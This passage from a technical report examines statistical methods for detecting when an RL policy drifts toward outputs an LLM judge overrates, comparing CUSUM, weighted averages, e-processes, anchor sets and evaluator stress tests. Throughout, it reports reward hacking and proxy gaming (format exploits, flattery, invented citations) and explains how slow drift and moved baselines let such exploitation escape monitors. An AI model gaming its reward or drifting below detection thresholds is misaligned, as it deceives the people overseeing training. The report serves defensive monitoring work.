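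The researchers should compare the gap at equal judge scores as well as after equal amounts of training. A policy trained with resets might have a larger gap at step 5,000 only because it has improved faster. If its gap is also larger at the same judge pass rate, say 80%, resets have led it towards outputs that the judge overrates. A smaller gap at the same pass rate would support Ackermann and colleagues' explanation. The human average would show whether people were better off in either case.

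With the noise in the worked example, scoring 1,800 outputs per policy would make a difference of 0.05 between two gaps equal to three standard errors. At a minute per output, the scoring would take a manageable 30 hours per policy. Training would probably take more resources, because exploitation can begin at very different times in runs with the same settings, so each method would need several runs. Repeating the experiment with a more accurate and a less accurate judge would test whether resets help only when the proxy is already good.

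## What does earlier detection cost in false alarms?

A lower alarm threshold detects drift earlier but produces more false alarms, and how many more depends on the test. When a test uses each checkpoint's reading separately, detecting a slow drift a few checkpoints sooner can multiply false alarms many times over. Tests that combine readings from successive checkpoints detect slow drift equally early with fewer false alarms, provided that the baseline is accurate and stays fixed.

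### Average run length and detection delay

Statisticians describe an alarm rule by two numbers. The *average run length* is the mean number of checkpoints before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the number of checkpoints between the start of a change and the alarm.

A single threshold controls both how soon a test detects a change and how often it raises false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a noisy series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112 of the same series.

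In the worked example, the team compares each measured gap with a precisely measured starting gap. The standard error is 0.025, so a drift of 0.005 per checkpoint is 0.2 standard errors. Without drift, a measured gap exceeds the starting gap by more than three standard errors with probability 0.00135, so the average run length before a false alarm is 1/0.00135 = 741 checks. With a threshold of two standard errors, the average falls to 44 checks.

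Teams usually track more than one metric. Suppose this team tracks ten, such as the overall gap and the gaps on nine kinds of prompt, and checks each one at 40 checkpoints, for 400 checks in total. The table shows how many false alarms to expect if nothing drifts, and when the alarm on the overall gap would typically go off if that gap did drift.

| Threshold (standard errors) | False alarms in 400 checks | Median alarm under drift | True gap at that point |
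|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | Checkpoint 6 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Checkpoint 11 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.01 | Checkpoint 16 | 0.080 |

Detecting the drift at checkpoint 6 instead of 11 therefore adds between eight and nine false alarms per run. If the metrics are computed from the same outputs, their errors will be correlated, so the false alarms will tend to come in clusters, although their expected number stays the same.

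A team that watches more metrics needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. For a 5% chance of any false alarm during the run, the threshold is 3.02 standard errors with one metric and 3.66 with ten independent metrics. The higher threshold delays the median alarm from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 14 or 15.

### What a false alarm costs a training team

Developers don't seem to have published figures on how much time false alarms take, but the worked example allows a rough estimate. The simplest response to an alarm is to have people score another 400 outputs from the same checkpoint, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at a minute each. Nine false alarms would add 60 hours of scoring to the 267 hours for routine audits.

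The delay to training could matter more. The runs by Liu and colleagues lasted about 120 hours, so nine pauses of 6 hours and 40 minutes would make such a run 50% longer. Having several people score at once would shorten the pauses. The team could also keep training while people score, but with a checkpoint every three hours, a real drift would widen the gap by about another 0.01 before the scoring was finished.

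A second reading can also lead the team to dismiss a real alarm. At checkpoint 11, the true gap is 2.2 standard errors. If the second reading must also exceed three standard errors, the team will dismiss about four out of five real alarms at that checkpoint. If it only has to exceed one standard error, the team will confirm 88% of real alarms, along with 16% of false ones.

Finding out when a problem began takes more work. In one case, the AI agent that Wang and colleagues used as a monitor correctly recognised reward hacking at the end of a run, but dated its onset to the final checkpoint because it had inspected too few intermediate ones. In a more successful case, the agent compared how often a suspicious kind of phrase appeared at different training steps. A team that investigates an alarm this thoroughly has to keep and examine many checkpoints, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

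After nine fruitless investigations in one run, a team has good reason to raise the threshold from two to three standard errors. That removes most of the false alarms but delays detection by five checkpoints. The team can also loosen the threshold informally. People who have dismissed eight alarms as noise may check the ninth less carefully or stop it by moving the baseline to the current checkpoint.

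Raising the threshold doesn't always prevent false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes monitors for the training of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, including one based on RankMe, which measures how many dimensions the model's internal representations use. With the procedure the researchers had fixed in advance, all three healthy runs set off false alarms, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 times the measured noise.

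The runs had different random seeds, and their normal levels differed by more than the noise within each run. RankMe was 814.2 in one run and 812.9 and 813.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. A team that uses one run's baseline for another needs to allow for these differences in the threshold. With only three runs, the researchers conclude only that false alarms took at least 140 steps to appear, while real faults set off an alarm within 60.

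### Three tests of the same readings

Let x(t) be the measured gap at checkpoint t minus the starting gap, in standard errors. In the worked example, the average value of x(t) is 0.2 × t.

The single-check rule, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when x(t) exceeds 3. It uses only the current reading, so three readings of 2.5 in a row would not set it off, even though a reading at least that high has only a 0.6% chance of occurring at any one check without drift.

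An exponentially weighted average gives earlier readings some influence:

A(t) = (1 − w) × A(t−1) + w × x(t)

The average starts at zero, and the weight w determines how quickly old readings fade. The same formula produced a moving baseline earlier, but here it smooths the readings while the baseline stays at the origin.

With w = 0.2, smoothing reduces the noise to a third of a standard error, so a threshold of three times the noise is 1.0 standard error. Without noise, the weighted average in the worked example would rise from 0.04 at the first checkpoint to 0.46 at the fifth and 0.93 at the eighth, then pass the threshold at the ninth, when it reaches 1.11.

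CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the readings after subtracting an allowance k from each:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. Without drift, the allowance pulls the sum down on average. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain that a negative sum only means that recent readings look normal, and resetting it to zero stops that old evidence from offsetting signs of a new shift. The best allowance is half the size of the shift the team wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error.

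With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the noise-free calculation for the worked example runs as follows:

| Checkpoint | Reading x(t) | Reading minus allowance | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

The sum passes the limit at checkpoint 10. This CUSUM's average run length is about 940 checks by a standard approximation, compared with 741 for the single-check rule.

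The single-check rule's median alarm at checkpoint 11 includes noise, so it isn't directly comparable with the noise-free crossings at checkpoints 9 and 10. The single-check rule's noise-free crossing is at checkpoint 15. Noise makes all three alarms earlier, and it shifts the single-check alarm most because one unusually high reading is enough to trigger it.

CUSUM has a larger advantage over a single-check threshold when the team wants very few false alarms. Suppose the team raises the average run length before a false alarm from about 1,000 checks to a million. The single-check threshold has to rise from 3.09 to 4.75 standard errors, which delays the median alarm by about eight checkpoints. The CUSUM limit has to rise from about 5 to 12, but the noise-free sum passes the higher limit at checkpoint 13, only three checkpoints after it passes the lower one, because each new reading by then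 adds about 2 to the sum.

The drawback of CUSUM is that it adds up baseline error along with drift. If the precisely measured starting gap is too low by its typical error of 0.005, every later reading is 0.2 standard errors too high. Without any drift, CUSUM then gives a false alarm after about 200 checks on average instead of about 940, and the single-check rule after about 390 instead of 741. If the team had scored only 400 outputs at the start, the typical error would be 0.025, and an underestimate of that size would set off CUSUM after about ten checks on average, again without any drift.

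### What the optimality results assume

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are very rare. He compared tests with the same average run length by their average delay, taking the worst case over both the time of the change and the readings before it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

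These theorems assume an abrupt change. Readings come independently from one known distribution until the change, and from another known distribution immediately afterwards. For long average run lengths G, the smallest possible delay is then approximately

ln(G) / D

where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Each reading after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and an average run length of G requires about ln(G) nats. For a jump of one standard error, D is 0.5, so with G = 1,000 the delay is about 14 checks.

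The single-check rule is optimal for a different goal, which Xie and colleagues describe as maximizing the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. It is therefore better suited to catching a policy that suddenly finds a powerful exploit than one that drifts.

These tests assume an abrupt change, but reward drift is gradual, as are many faults in the factories where engineers have used the tests for decades. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, observed that detection delays after sudden shifts were well documented, although real alarms may result from gradual ones. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, wrote that the field still focused mostly on sudden shifts.

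The assumption that readings are independent can also fail. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change detection for monitoring language models, but suggests looking for changes in how each measurement depends on the previous ones. In the worked example, reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint would make their sampling errors persist from one reading to the next. Much of this error would cancel if the team also used those prompts for the starting measurement. If the starting measurement used different prompts, the error would act like a mistake in the baseline, and CUSUM would add it up.

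### Published delays under steady drift

Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, calculated how long several tests take to detect a mean that rises at a constant rate. Two entries by Knoth in the manual for a statistical software package reproduce their results. *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* covers the single-check rule, and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* covers weighted averages. Both tests in the table have an average run length of about 465 checks and raise an alarm for changes in either direction.

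| Drift per check (standard errors) | Single-check rule | Weighted average, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 136.7 checks | 85.9 checks |
| 0.0237 | 54.0 | 34.0 |
| 0.100 | 19.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.178 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.237 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 1.000 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The worked example's drift of 0.2 falls between two rows of the table. The single-check rule would take about 11 checks to detect it, and the weighted average would take between 8 and 9. Because it includes earlier readings, the weighted average detects this drift two or three checkpoints sooner. At a drift of 0.0237, it is 20 checkpoints sooner, which is half of a 40-checkpoint run. When the mean rises by a whole standard error at each check, the two rules take almost the same number of checks.

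The best weight depends on the speed of the drift. An average with w = 0.133 takes 77 checks to detect the slowest drift in the table, while one with w = 0.5 takes 103. For the fastest drift, the larger weight is quicker, taking 3.1 checks instead of 3.6. A small weight, which gives old readings more influence, is better for a team worried about slow drift.

A team that wants to keep the single-check rule can add a second condition, such as an alarm when four of five successive readings exceed a lower limit. At a drift of 0.0237, this reduces the delay from 54 to 41 checks, with both limits adjusted to control false alarms. This provides more than half the benefit of the weighted average, and people can apply the rule by looking at a chart.

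CUSUM and weighted averages perform about equally well under drift. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces results from Zou and colleagues for tests that run for an average of about 1,730 checks before a false alarm. To detect a drift of 0.01, CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 takes an average of 61.8 checks, and a weighted average with w = 0.11 takes 58.8. Changing the CUSUM allowance has a larger effect. Detection takes 56.9 checks with an allowance of 0.25 and 69.3 with 0.75.

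By contrast, the best weighted average takes 23% longer than CUSUM to detect an abrupt shift, according to earlier research summarised in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009). CUSUM's optimality is therefore a weak reason to prefer it for slow drift.

Zou and colleagues also tested a method for straight-line trends, which compares the readings with possible trends and raises an alarm when one fits much better than no change. It performed best overall when the average run length was very long. At practical run lengths, a version of the weighted average also gave balanced protection against drifts of different speeds.

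### Why slower drifts are caught at smaller gaps

A simple formula shows how the delay depends on the speed of the drift. Suppose the gap grows by c standard errors per checkpoint. After i checkpoints, the average reading is c × i. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reading then supplies (c × i)²/2 nats of evidence on average. Adding this up over n checkpoints gives approximately

c² × n³ / 6

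because the sum of the first n squares is roughly n³/3. As with an abrupt change, an average run length of G requires about ln(G) nats. Setting the two equal gives the delay:

n ≈ (6 × ln(G) / c²)^(1/3)

The delay is about 10 checkpoints with G = 1,000 and c = 0.2, as in the worked example. If the drift is a tenth as fast (c = 0.02), the delay is about 47 checkpoints.

The formula is based on a general result proved in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021). When a change develops over time, the smallest possible delay is approximately the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach ln(G). The approximation becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare.

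A drift that is ten times slower takes less than five times as long to detect, so the team catches it at a smaller gap. That gap is 0.9 standard errors (0.023 in the worked example), compared with 2.0 (0.051) for the faster drift. The team can detect the smaller gap because it has more readings to combine, which reduces the noise.

But the slower drift goes unnoticed for longer, so more outputs pass through before the alarm. Suppose the team uses 1,000 outputs from each checkpoint, for instance to train another model. With the faster drift, the judge would have passed about 260 more outputs than people would have by the time of the alarm, compared with about 550 more with the slower drift. The total excess roughly doubles, even though the final gap is less than half as large.

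For a steady drift, the delay grows with the cube root of ln(G), so reducing false alarms adds little delay. Raising the average run length from 1,000 checks to a million doubles ln(G), which would double the delay for an abrupt change but adds only 26% for a steady drift, or between two and three checkpoints in the worked example. The increase is small because evidence accumulates faster as the gap grows.

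The calculation is idealised because it adds up evidence from the true start of the drift and uses its true slope, neither of which a team would know. Liang and colleagues show that a CUSUM can try many possible starts and slopes and still achieve the same approximate delay when false alarms are extremely rare. At ordinary run lengths, a test that searches for the start and slope will need somewhat more evidence.

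The table shows how rough the formula is by comparing it with published CUSUM results from Zou and colleagues and with simulations in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift*. The Shiryaev-Roberts test is related to CUSUM and adds up the evidence for all possible starting times.

| Drift per check (standard errors) | Average run length | Formula | Published delay |
|---|---|---|---|
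| 0.1 | 1,730 | 16 checks | 14 to 15 checks (CUSUM) |
| 0.01 | 1,730 | 76 | 57 to 69 (CUSUM) |
| 0.1 | 500 | 16 | 13 (Shiryaev-Roberts) |
| 0.01 | 500 | 72 | 50 (Shiryaev-Roberts) |
| 0.001 | 500 | 334 | 177 (Shiryaev-Roberts) |

In every row, the tests detect drift sooner than the formula predicts, partly because noise often pushes the evidence over the limit early. The limit of ln(G) is stricter than necessary, since Liang and colleagues prove that it gives an average run length of at least G, and the actual average can be much longer. For very slow drifts, some early detections are effectively false alarms that happen to occur during a drift. At a drift of 0.001, the simulated delay of 177 checks is more than a third of the average time to a false alarm without any drift.

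### When the formula stops working

The cube-root rule holds only if the test looks back far enough. To save computation, some tests consider only changes that began within a recent window. According to Liang and colleagues, the window should be at least as long as the delay the formula predicts, which is 10 checkpoints for the worked example and 47 for the slower drift. A team that set its window to 10 checkpoints would lose most of the advantage on the slower drift. The single-check rule is the extreme case because it considers only the current checkpoint.

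With a moving baseline, the evidence of drift also stops accelerating. With a weight of 0.2, the difference in the worked example levels off at one standard error, and the noise-free CUSUM passes its limit at checkpoint 17 instead of 10. With the slower drift, the difference levels off at 0.1 standard errors, below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum returns to zero however long the drift continues. The same happens when the team applies CUSUM to the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, which average 0.2 standard errors even with the faster drift.

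A short run may end before the alarm. For the slower drift, the formula predicts a delay of 47 checkpoints, so a 40-checkpoint run would finish first. With G = 1,000, the slowest drift that would be detected by checkpoint 40, according to the formula, is 0.025 standard errors per checkpoint. That drift adds about 0.025 to the gap over the whole run, so undetected drifts are small by the end. They could still matter if the next run starts from the final checkpoint and takes a new baseline there.

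The average run length is also hard to interpret when a run is much shorter than the average. A value of 1,000 means roughly a 4% chance of a false alarm in 40 checks. Teams may find it easier to limit that probability directly, as an e-process does. For short production runs, factory engineers use a truncated average, which counts a run without an alarm as ending at its last inspection. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) used this measure and found that, in many settings, a weighted average detected shifts about 15% to 40% sooner than a single-check rule when the shifts were 1% to 5%. For shifts of 10% or more, both needed only one or two inspections.

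Leaving out missed changes can make a test look much faster than it is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory of detecting abrupt changes to language models that begin to invent facts partway through an answer. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the smallest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases. Including missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

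The invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so many ended before a detector had collected enough evidence. Itkin attributes most of the remaining shortfall to the best detectors' score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence the theory assumed was available. Reward drift persists and grows, which gives a test more time, but a team that averages only over the drifts it caught would make the same mistake.

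## How well do fixed references and sequential tests catch small shifts?

A sequential test can reliably catch small shifts, but only in the quantity it measures. In Li's anchor-set experiment, a betting-based test detected a slight change in a judge that a more traditional test mostly missed. In the worked example, the judge never changes, so the same anchor set would not reveal the drift. To detect it, a team has to apply the test to fresh human scores.

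### How an e-process works

An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, so growing wealth is evidence of a change.

In the worked example, let d be the judge's score for an output minus the person's score, so d is 1, 0 or −1. The gap starts at zero, so 1 and −1 are equally likely. A gambler who suspects that the judge now overrates the policy's outputs starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of it on each new output:

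W(n) = W(n−1) × (1 + λ × d(n))

The gambler can use all earlier outputs to choose λ, but has to choose it before the next score arrives. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook treatment, allows any bet whose average multiplier is at most 1 when the claim is true. Here are four bets with λ = 0.4:

| Output | Judge | Person | d | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
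| 2 | Pass | Pass | 0 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Fail | Pass | −1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1.4 | 1.18 |

A wealth of 1.18 is almost no evidence. One win and one loss together reduce a wealth of 1 to 0.84, so disagreements that split evenly gradually shrink the gambler's wealth. Nine wins without a loss would raise it from 1 to more than 20.

The alarm threshold comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, so a 5% limit on false alarms gives a threshold of 20. If 6% of gamblers reached 20 and stopped, their wealth alone would average 1.2 units across all gamblers. That is more than the 1 unit each started with, which is impossible in a fair game. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that Ville presented this result as a theorem about gamblers' ruin.

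A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm across the whole run, however often the team checks. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, so frequent checks make at least one false alarm likely.

The hypothesis that nothing has changed can also cover a range of possibilities, such as any gap up to 0.05. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), the gambler then plays a separate game against each possibility, and the e-process is the smallest wealth among them.

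### Betting on the worked example

The table shows how a gambler who makes the same bet on each of the 400 outputs per checkpoint would do if luck played no part.

| Bet (λ) | Lowest wealth on the way | Wealth passes 20 at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | Checkpoint 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | Checkpoint 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Checkpoint 11 |
| 0.4 | Practically zero | Checkpoint 20 |

Large bets lose heavily while the gap is small, and later bets then have to recover those losses. The best bet for a constant gap is roughly the gap divided by the share of outputs on which the judge and the person disagree. With 25% disagreement, λ = 0.4 suits a gap of 0.10, which the example reaches only at checkpoint 20.

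With λ = 0.1, the logarithm of the wealth is almost the same sum as in the earlier CUSUM calculation. But the wealth is never reset, whereas CUSUM resets negative sums to zero, so earlier losses delay the alarm when drift starts late. After 20 checkpoints without drift, the wealth would have shrunk to about 0.00004, and the alarm would come 14 checkpoints after the drift began instead of 8. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) derives the same pattern for abrupt changes, with a delay that is longer when the change comes later and shorter when the change is larger.

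One remedy is to start a new gambler with 1 unit at every checkpoint and add up all the gamblers' wealth. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test, called an e-detector. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1,000 checks. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, the total passes 1,000 at checkpoint 10, and the delay would barely change if the drift started later. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it limits how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

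Restarting also helped in simulations of gradual drift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that such drift was harder for every method it tested to detect, because evidence builds up slowly at first. One betting test's median delay grew by 21 to 25 observations for every 1,000 that came before the drift. A method that restarted its bets took only two or three more observations to detect the drift when the period before it was 2.7 times longer.

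A betting-based test can also change which feature of the outputs it bets on, which is useful when nobody knows how a policy will exploit the reward. The methods that Zhou and colleagues tested use past data to pick the feature that seems to be shifting, then bet on it next. On three real datasets, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. They need a comparison sample from before the change, and as few as 30 items were enough to keep false alarms under control. The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds if that sample is also used to choose the bets.

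### Li's anchor experiment

Li applied e-processes to an anchor set. At regular intervals, the current judge scored a randomly chosen anchor item, and the e-processes tested whether the difference between the judge's score and the human label had moved from its starting average. Each of the five scoring criteria had one e-process for greater leniency and one for greater strictness. An alarm required one of the ten to reach 100, which kept the total chance of a false alarm below 10%.

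The experiment used two datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. Li ran the main experiments with 60 random seeds per setting.

In the subtlest test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Its average scores differed from the original judge's by −0.01 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. In a harsher test, a prompt telling the original judge to be strict lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

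Li compared the e-process with two other tests on the same anchor scores. One was the common practice of repeating a z-test after every new score. The other was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 separate streams without a change. The first figure in each cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR.

| Test | False alarms without a change | Caught the new model | Caught the strict prompt |
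|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test's detections mean little, because it also raised an alarm in most streams where nothing had changed. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. Page–Hinkley detected the new model in 8% of HelpSteer2 runs, no better than its false-alarm rate, but it did much better on TL;DR. Page–Hinkley's sensitivity depends on its settings, as CUSUM's depends on the allowance, so a version tuned for smaller shifts might have performed better.

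Elsewhere, Li reports that the e-process detected the new model in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs. The 97% in the comparison probably excludes two runs in which the alarm went off before the change.

These results required many anchor scores. The table shows how often the e-process caught the new model with different anchor sets.

| Anchor items | How often the judge scored one | Anchor scores after the change | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
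|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 items | About 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, the median delay on HelpSteer2 was 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. A team that has an anchor set but rarely uses it therefore has little protection against a small change. The experiment varied the number of items and the frequency together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but 45 scores are few for detecting a shift of at most 0.07.

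Scoring anchors frequently also helps a team tell whether the judge or the product changed. A stricter judge gives new outputs lower scores, which can look like a decline in the product. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or within a set window of items after it. With 200 anchors and a window of 300 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with the strict prompt, and in none on TL;DR. With 50 rarely scored anchors, a window of 50 items and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, it made this error in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed.

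Li also tested whether the product monitor could detect a drop in quality confined to one topic. A cheaper judge scored every item, and a strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of them, depending on the budget. When the drop was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics missed it in every run at every budget, because averaging diluted the change. A monitor with a separate e-process for each topic had too little data at the 10% budget and missed 98% of mild drops, but it missed only half at 20% and just over a quarter at 30%. When the drop was severe, the pooled monitor missed 68% of runs at the 20% budget and 58% at 30%, while the per-topic monitor missed 12% and 5%.

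### Slow drift that an anchor set cannot reveal

Every change in Li's experiment was abrupt, so the detection rates don't apply to a judge that changes gradually. The largest shift from the new model was 0.07, which equals 14 of the 0.005 steps in the worked example. If the judge became more lenient by one such step at a time, the early anchor scores would contain almost no evidence of the change, and the gamblers would lose money on them.

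Li's product monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, so it can't detect a judge that becomes more lenient. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why the rule never attributed the new model's leniency to the product. In training, the proxy reward normally rises, so a monitor that checks only for falling scores would miss the change.

Both parts of Li's system would miss the drift in the worked example. The product monitor counts the judge's rising pass rate as an improvement, and the anchor scores stay flat. Li's guarantees limit the chance of any alarm to 20% in this case, and any alarm would be due to chance rather than the drift.

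The anchor set would also understate how often the judge passes outputs that people fail. Suppose its items resemble the starting policy's outputs, and at every checkpoint the judge passes 25% of the anchor items that people fail. Training makes outputs that the judge passes more common, so the judge passes a growing share of the policy's failing outputs. By checkpoint 40, people fail 30% of the policy's outputs, and the judge passes 75% of those.

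Using the anchor results to correct the judge's scores could make them less accurate. On the anchors, the judge passes 75% of the items that people pass and 25% of the items they fail. If these rates also held for new outputs and people passed a share p of them, the judge would pass 0.25 + 0.5p. At checkpoint 10, the judge passes 60% of outputs, so the corrected estimate would be p = 70%. People actually pass 55%, which is closer to the uncorrected 60%.

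Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for other models. Even moderate differences in the judge's error rates between models materially distorted the estimates, and the distortion was greatest in comparisons between models. The same problem can arise between successive checkpoints, since each is a different model.

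A judge's accuracy can also fall when a policy is trained against it. Liu and colleagues found that agreement on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how well their judges worked in training.

An average over the anchors can hide a change in the judge. On HelpSteer2's correctness criterion, the two Gemini models' averages differed by only 0.008, yet the two models gave different scores to 30% of the items. A policy trained on the new scores could therefore move in a new direction. Zhang and Yang recommend checking more than the average before a new judge takes over. If only the average has moved, a team can adjust the scores. If the ranking of items has changed, the team should have the new judge rescore the old items. It should reject the new judge if that judge no longer distinguishes between items.

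### Stopping after consecutive declines

A simpler approach is to stop training when quality keeps falling. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms that train many customers' models at once. It compares each score on an outside quality test with the previous one. After two declines in a row, it ends the run, frees the hardware and keeps the best checkpoint. Any rise resets the count.

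The researchers tested EvalStop only in simulations. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest it kept rising. EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the runs where quality fell and 1.5% of those where it kept rising. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off stopped 38% of the first group and a quarter of the second, because the simulated loss levelled off in both.

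EvalStop became less accurate as noise increased. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.05, it caught 89% of the bad runs and stopped 7% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% and stopped 14%. Waiting for more declines worked poorly because the simulated platform tested each run after every 15% of training, which left few tests after the peak. Requiring four declines reduced the number of stopped runs from 93 to 2.

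In the worked example, human scores never fall on average, but noise would still cause EvalStop to stop nearly every run. Suppose it uses the human pass rate on 400 fresh outputs per checkpoint, with a standard error of 0.025. If three readings have the same true value, all six possible orders are equally likely, so the chance of two declines in a row is one in six. The slow improvement of 0.005 per checkpoint reduces this to about 12%. EvalStop would still stop half of the runs by about checkpoint 7 and almost all of them by checkpoint 40, even though people preferred the later policies.

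The team could instead apply the rule to the reward gap and stop after two rises in a row. Half of the drifting runs would then stop by about checkpoint 4, but half of the runs without drift would stop by about checkpoint 5. The rule suits large, precisely measured falls like those in the simulations. It ignores the size of each change and all earlier readings, and a test needs both to detect slow drift.

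### Changing the format to test the judge

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test for finding reasons to distrust a high score. The test rewrites an output in ten ways, and the judge scores every version. Five versions change the format but keep the meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other five keep the format but change the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting its key information.

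Let F be the average fall in score after a change of format and C the average fall after a change of content. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the test calculates

F / (F + C)

and flags the output if the result exceeds 0.6. In one of the paper's examples of an honest improvement, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, which gives 0.35. In an example of exploitation, F was 0.31, while changing the content *raised* the score by 0.12. The formula then gives 1.6, outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper states, though the output is still flagged.

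The full system combines this stress test with two others, which track the correlation between judge and human scores and look for invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled items, it found roughly three-quarters of the exploits, and roughly three-quarters of its flags were correct. The stress test alone caught 76% of exploits that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because these survive a change of format.

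The test's response to the worked example therefore depends on why the judge overrates some outputs. If every output that the judge passes but people fail counts as an exploit, the share of exploits rises from 12.5% at the start to 22.5% at checkpoint 40. Akter and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.2% and intervene when the test flags more than 10% of a sample.

If all the exploits depend on format, the test flags about 15% of outputs at the start and 22% at checkpoint 40. The alarm goes off before any drift because the judge was already wrong about many outputs, but the team could detect the drift by comparing the flagged share with its starting value. If none of the exploits depend on format, the flagged share rises only from about 7% to 8% and the alarm never goes off, so the team would need another measurement to detect the drift.

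Tracking the correlation between judge and human scores caught 67% to 71% of the exploits that did not depend on format. In a run with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and an alarm went off at the fourth, after a drop of 0.15. Calculating this correlation requires human scores, and people supplied labels at all ten checkpoints in the experiments, although the paper presents the system as needing no new human labels between calibrations.

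Correlation responds slowly to the drift in the worked example. It falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.47 at checkpoint 20 and 0.33 at checkpoint 40. It would not have dropped by 0.15 until about checkpoint 39, when the reward gap is already 0.195. An e-process on the same human scores would typically have raised an alarm about 30 checkpoints earlier.

The choice of baseline could delay the correlation alarm further. Akter and colleagues calibrate the system on the first five checkpoints and recalibrate it every 20. If the team reset the expected correlation to 0.47 at checkpoint 20, the remaining drop by checkpoint 40 would be 0.14, and on average the alarm would not go off during the run.

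## How can a worn-out baseline be replaced without losing the starting point?

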